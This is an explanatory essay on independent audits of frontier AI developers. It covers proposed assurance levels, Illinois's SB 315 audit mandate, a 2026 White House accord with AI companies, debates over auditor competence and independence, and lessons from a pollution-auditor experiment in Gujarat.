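In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) propose that outside reviewers check whether developers keep the promises in their safety frameworks. Twelve companies had published frameworks by May 2025, and two of them, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42, had committed to such reviews. Homewood and colleagues expect staff to follow the rules more carefully if they know a reviewer is coming. Some employees might also tell a reviewer about problems they had kept from senior managers, although others might stay quiet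 to protect their jobs or the company's value.

A safety framework is a better basis for a review than a general management standard because it deals with catastrophic risks directly. In the biological weapons example, a reviewer would have to check that the developer had run the test its framework required. But Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance from adequacy, which is whether following the framework would keep the risks acceptably low. A developer could comply fully with an inadequate framework, and a favourable review might then give the public a false sense of security. Vague promises are also a problem, because a developer that says only that it "may" consult outside experts complies whether or not it does, and reviewing compliance becomes a formality.

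Homewood and colleagues suggest that companies replace such promises with specific conditions and responses. A framework could, for example, require the company to bring in outside experts before release if a score exceeds a certain level. This would give compliance auditors something definite to check, but someone with technical knowledge would still have to judge whether the level was low enough.

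Few firms could do both jobs. Homewood and colleagues rate the four largest accounting firms high on compliance review experience and low on AI expertise, while evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research get the opposite ratings. Specialist AI audit firms, some of which check companies against ISO/IEC 42001, fall in between, but they mostly know the products that other companies build on frontier models. One solution is to hire an accounting firm and an evaluator together, but that would cost more to arrange and could make it unclear which firm was to blame if they missed something.

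## The argument for third-party audit of AI developers, and who may do it

If a developer announces that its new model can't materially help anyone build a biological weapon, customers and governments have little way to check. They can question the public product, but they can't tell which version the developer tested, whether its filters were on, or whether the published account left out the worst results. The developer can't simply publish everything, because some of the test material could help a would-be attacker, other records contain trade secrets, and much of the rest would mean little to non-specialists.

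An auditor with secure access to the evidence could bridge this gap. Companies already show confidential records to financial auditors, and investors rely on the auditors' conclusions without seeing the records. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, founded a non-profit institute called AVERI to promote a similar arrangement for frontier AI. In the paper that sets out the idea, he and his colleagues propose that outside auditors verify developers' safety and security claims and judge the developers' practices against relevant standards.

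Advocates of third-party audit argue mainly that developers have a conflict of interest. The managers who decide whether a model is safe enough to release also want to release it before a competitor does. Outsiders may also notice what insiders have missed. Government testers in the UK and US have found safety problems before a release, and the developers then dealt with them.

Brundage and colleagues also expect audits to help careful developers commercially. At present a careless developer can make the same safety claims as a careful one at lower cost, and customers struggle to tell them apart. With a credible audit, a hospital could choose between models without hiring its own experts, and an insurer could price risks that some insurers now refuse to cover. But this works best if nearly every developer takes part, because those that skip the audit save money and time.

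Government inspectors could do the same job without worrying about losing a client. Brundage and colleagues do not want to rely entirely on governments to have enough staff and act quickly enough. They would have private auditors answer to a body like the PCAOB, which inspects the auditors of companies listed on US stock markets. This "auditor of auditors" could withdraw accreditation from audit firms that did poor work.

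The case that outsiders need someone to check AI developers on their behalf is strong. The evidence that private auditors would do this well is weaker, because most of it comes from other industries. Some of the paper's co-authors also work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that could gain business from the plan.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

An auditor who spends three weeks testing one model can't be as confident as one who spends years inside the company. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers know how much confidence to place in an audit's findings.

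AAL-1 offers limited assurance. Over a few weeks, or at most a few months, the auditor tests several versions of one system, with its filters on and off, and reads the model's chain of thought. The auditor also sees some internal documents and interviews key staff, but largely takes the company's word. Such an audit could reveal dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, but it would probably miss abilities that take more skill to uncover, and any model the company hadn't mentioned.

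AAL-2, or moderate assurance, takes months and covers the company's practices as well as one or more of its systems. Auditors get "grey-box" access, which means they see some but not all of a model's internal workings. They can remove every safeguard, examine samples of training logs and records of computing power, and interview staff in several departments. They repeat some of the developer's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. They should be able to catch sloppy work and selective reporting, but perhaps not a determined cover-up.

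At AAL-3 (high assurance), the lead auditor stays for years and has white-box access to every model. The auditor can examine any decision or system, follow internal communications about safety, and monitor major training runs as they happen. This should expose most concealment, but the auditor could still miss a sophisticated deception or a flaw that nobody in the industry knows about.

AAL-4 offers very high assurance, even if the company is trying to cheat. Several independently chosen teams work continuously, inspect buildings at short notice and test samples of computer chips for tampering. Brundage and colleagues borrow here from how arms control treaties are verified, and suggest that the US and China might one day need such audits to check each other's compliance with an AI agreement.

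They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. A developer might count as leading if, within the past year, it has produced a system no more than three months behind the best. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 would be ready by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 could be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with heavy investment.

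They roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. Frontier developers can afford this, so the shortage of qualified auditors and the developers' reluctance to give them access are probably bigger obstacles than the price. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would fall short of even an AAL-1 audit, because the certifier doesn't normally test what a model can do.

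### Illinois makes audits compulsory

Illinois was the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The Senate passed the law, SB 315, by 52 votes to 5 in May 2026, and the House by 110 to none, as LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records. The governor signed it in July. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits start in 2028.

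Each large developer must publish a safety framework and update it every year. The framework must cover catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, internal governance, outside evaluations and the risks of models the company uses internally.

The auditor must be competent and independent, and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards". The law also sets rules for the auditor's access and for reporting, keeping and publishing the results. But it exempts some information from the state's freedom of information act, so the public may learn less than the state does. Developers that break the law face civil penalties, but the law gives private citizens no right to sue.

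Other legislators have been more hesitant. New York dropped an audit clause from its frontier AI law, the RAISE Act. In the U.S. House of Representatives, a June 2026 discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* included a subtitle on independent verification.

Opponents of SB 315 objected that no recognised standards exist for such an audit, which is partly true. In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" are the rules for auditing financial statements. They cover how to plan an audit, gather evidence and stay independent, and much of this would carry over to AI. But they don't cover how to find out whether a model can help someone build a weapon, or how much help is too much.

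The IIA held back its own mandatory requirements on AI for a similar reason. Illinois has instead given the profession until 2028 to agree on methods. A deadline may well produce standards faster than waiting would, but if the methods aren't ready by then, auditors will probably fall back on checking documents.

### The White House accord

The federal government has chosen a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI, with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, now part of SpaceX. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

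The companies agreed to four layers of control. They will monitor what their models can do and how they behave, and set up an internal team to make sure the monitoring works and any problems get fixed. They will also "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). An independent committee of each company's board will receive reports from the other three layers.

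Most internal auditors would recognise this structure and its main weakness, which is that the outside auditor has to assess only whether the controls are "operating as intended". A filter could work as its designers intended and still let through questions about how to make a virus more infectious. A company could meet the commitment with an audit at AAL-2, or with a brief review that fell short of AAL-1.

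The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026. They will also announce a timetable for their technical controls by then, and have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. They will "aim" to have the board committee meet by that January date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The article, a Reuters report, doesn't name an auditor for any of the six companies.

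The companies have agreed to hire auditors at least a month before the deadline for the standards the auditors will presumably use. This could work well if the auditors help to identify gaps, but an auditor who helps to design a control shouldn't later judge it. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

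### Who is qualified

In *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026), the chief executive of Schellman, argues that the accord has a serious gap because it does not define who is qualified to assess a developer or what independence requires. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design its controls, or agree to a scope so narrow that it left out the main risks, and customers might still take the result as a general endorsement.

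Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent checks on the quality of assessors' work. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter entry rules could keep out some of its competitors. It has also certified Anthropic's AI management system, and Desai's proposal would require it to disclose that commercial relationship if Anthropic hired it under the accord. Even so, the criticism is correct. The accord's signatories plan to meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices, so the companies under audit could end up writing the rules for their auditors.

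Weak audit rules could do more harm than having no audits. Brundage and colleagues expect developers to use audits in court as evidence that they took reasonable care. A negligent developer could use a superficial audit the same way. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

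Nobody has yet had to apply the wording of the Illinois law, so whether an ISACA credential would be enough there can only be inferred. An AAIA holder has a good claim to know auditing standards, because ISACA publishes its own and every holder already has an audit or accounting qualification. Competence is harder to show, because the law concerns catastrophic risk and the AAIA exam doesn't require candidates to test a model or judge whether it could help with a biological attack. The certificate is also no evidence of independence, which depends on who employs the auditor and what else the auditor sells to the client.

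An AAIA holder working alone would therefore probably not satisfy the Illinois wording, on a sensible reading of "competence", but could be useful in a mixed team, checking approvals and records while specialists tested the models. An evaluator such as METR might have the opposite problem. Desai also thinks both kinds of expertise are necessary, and Brundage and colleagues would let the lead auditor in an AAL-2 audit bring in subcontractors for fields such as security and biology.

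The accountants have begun to combine the two without ISACA. The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, has a joint offering with AIUC, a company that certifies and insures AI agents. It pairs a SOC 2 examination with certification against AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1. In a SOC 2 examination, an accounting firm reports on a company's controls over matters such as security and privacy. The AIUC-1 certification includes quarterly technical tests of the agents. Desai calls the joint offering a promising step, though not a guarantee that the assessors are competent or independent.

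This competes with ISACA's route because only a licensed accounting firm can issue a SOC 2 report. An AAIA holder could work on the examination, but the firm's licence would matter more than the certificate. Quarterly tests also suit AI better than an annual visit. However, the offering is mainly for companies that sell AI agents, and passing it would be little evidence of whether a frontier developer could contain its most capable internal model. AIUC has an advantage over an ordinary certifier because it may have to pay for the damage if it insures an agent that it has wrongly approved.

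### Who pays the auditor

Most auditors lose money if they displease a client, and an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how badly this can distort their work. The state required certain factories to hire outside auditors to measure their pollution, and the factories chose and paid the auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in which the researchers worked with the state regulator to test a different system.

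The experiment covered 473 factories. About half continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technicians then repeated a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust from chimneys), when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. The factories they audited also cut pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between factories, presumably because they expected the regulator to see accurate readings and act on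 them.

The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so it's hard to say how much each one helped. But the results are strong evidence that competent auditors will produce false reports if their clients choose and pay them and nobody checks.

Illinois requires auditors to be independent, but LegiScan's summary of SB 315 does not mention random assignment, a central pool or repeat measurements. If developers choose and pay their auditors, the arrangement will resemble Gujarat's old system in the ways that mattered most. Illinois does have publication rules, which could help outsiders spot poor work, though less so if auditors leave bad results out of their reports. In New York City, the state comptroller's staff found problems with the hiring audits partly because employers had published them.

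Price competition could make the problem worse. In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), an auditor at A-LIGN, another firm that assesses technology companies, calls for rules under the White House accord, partly to stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Like Schellman, A-LIGN would benefit from such rules, but the concern is reasonable, because a developer that wants only a favourable report has no reason to pay for a thorough one.

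Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard contract terms stop developers from shopping around for a lenient firm, and that people wait for a time before moving between a developer and an auditor. However, they insist on a payer other than the developer only at AAL-3 and above. They recommend AAL-1 and AAL-2 for now, so developers could still pay for the audits most likely to happen soon. The Gujarat auditors took fairly simple measurements, which suggests that who pays matters at the lower levels too.

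Paying auditors from a central pool looks like a more practical Gujarat remedy to copy than assigning them at random. Random assignment works best with many auditors, and only a few organisations can currently evaluate a frontier model. Some of them might have a conflict of interest with the developer they were assigned. SB 315 already requires large developers to pay fees to the state, and legislators could use a similar charge to fund audits.

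Repeat checks could start even sooner. A developer could keep a copy of the model that the auditor examined, and a second team could rerun a random sample of the tests. Unlike two teams measuring the same chimney, who should get almost the same number, two teams questioning the same model might disagree for innocent reasons, so a discrepancy wouldn't prove that the auditor had been lenient. But an auditor who expected a second team to rerun some of the tests would have less to gain from pleasing the client.
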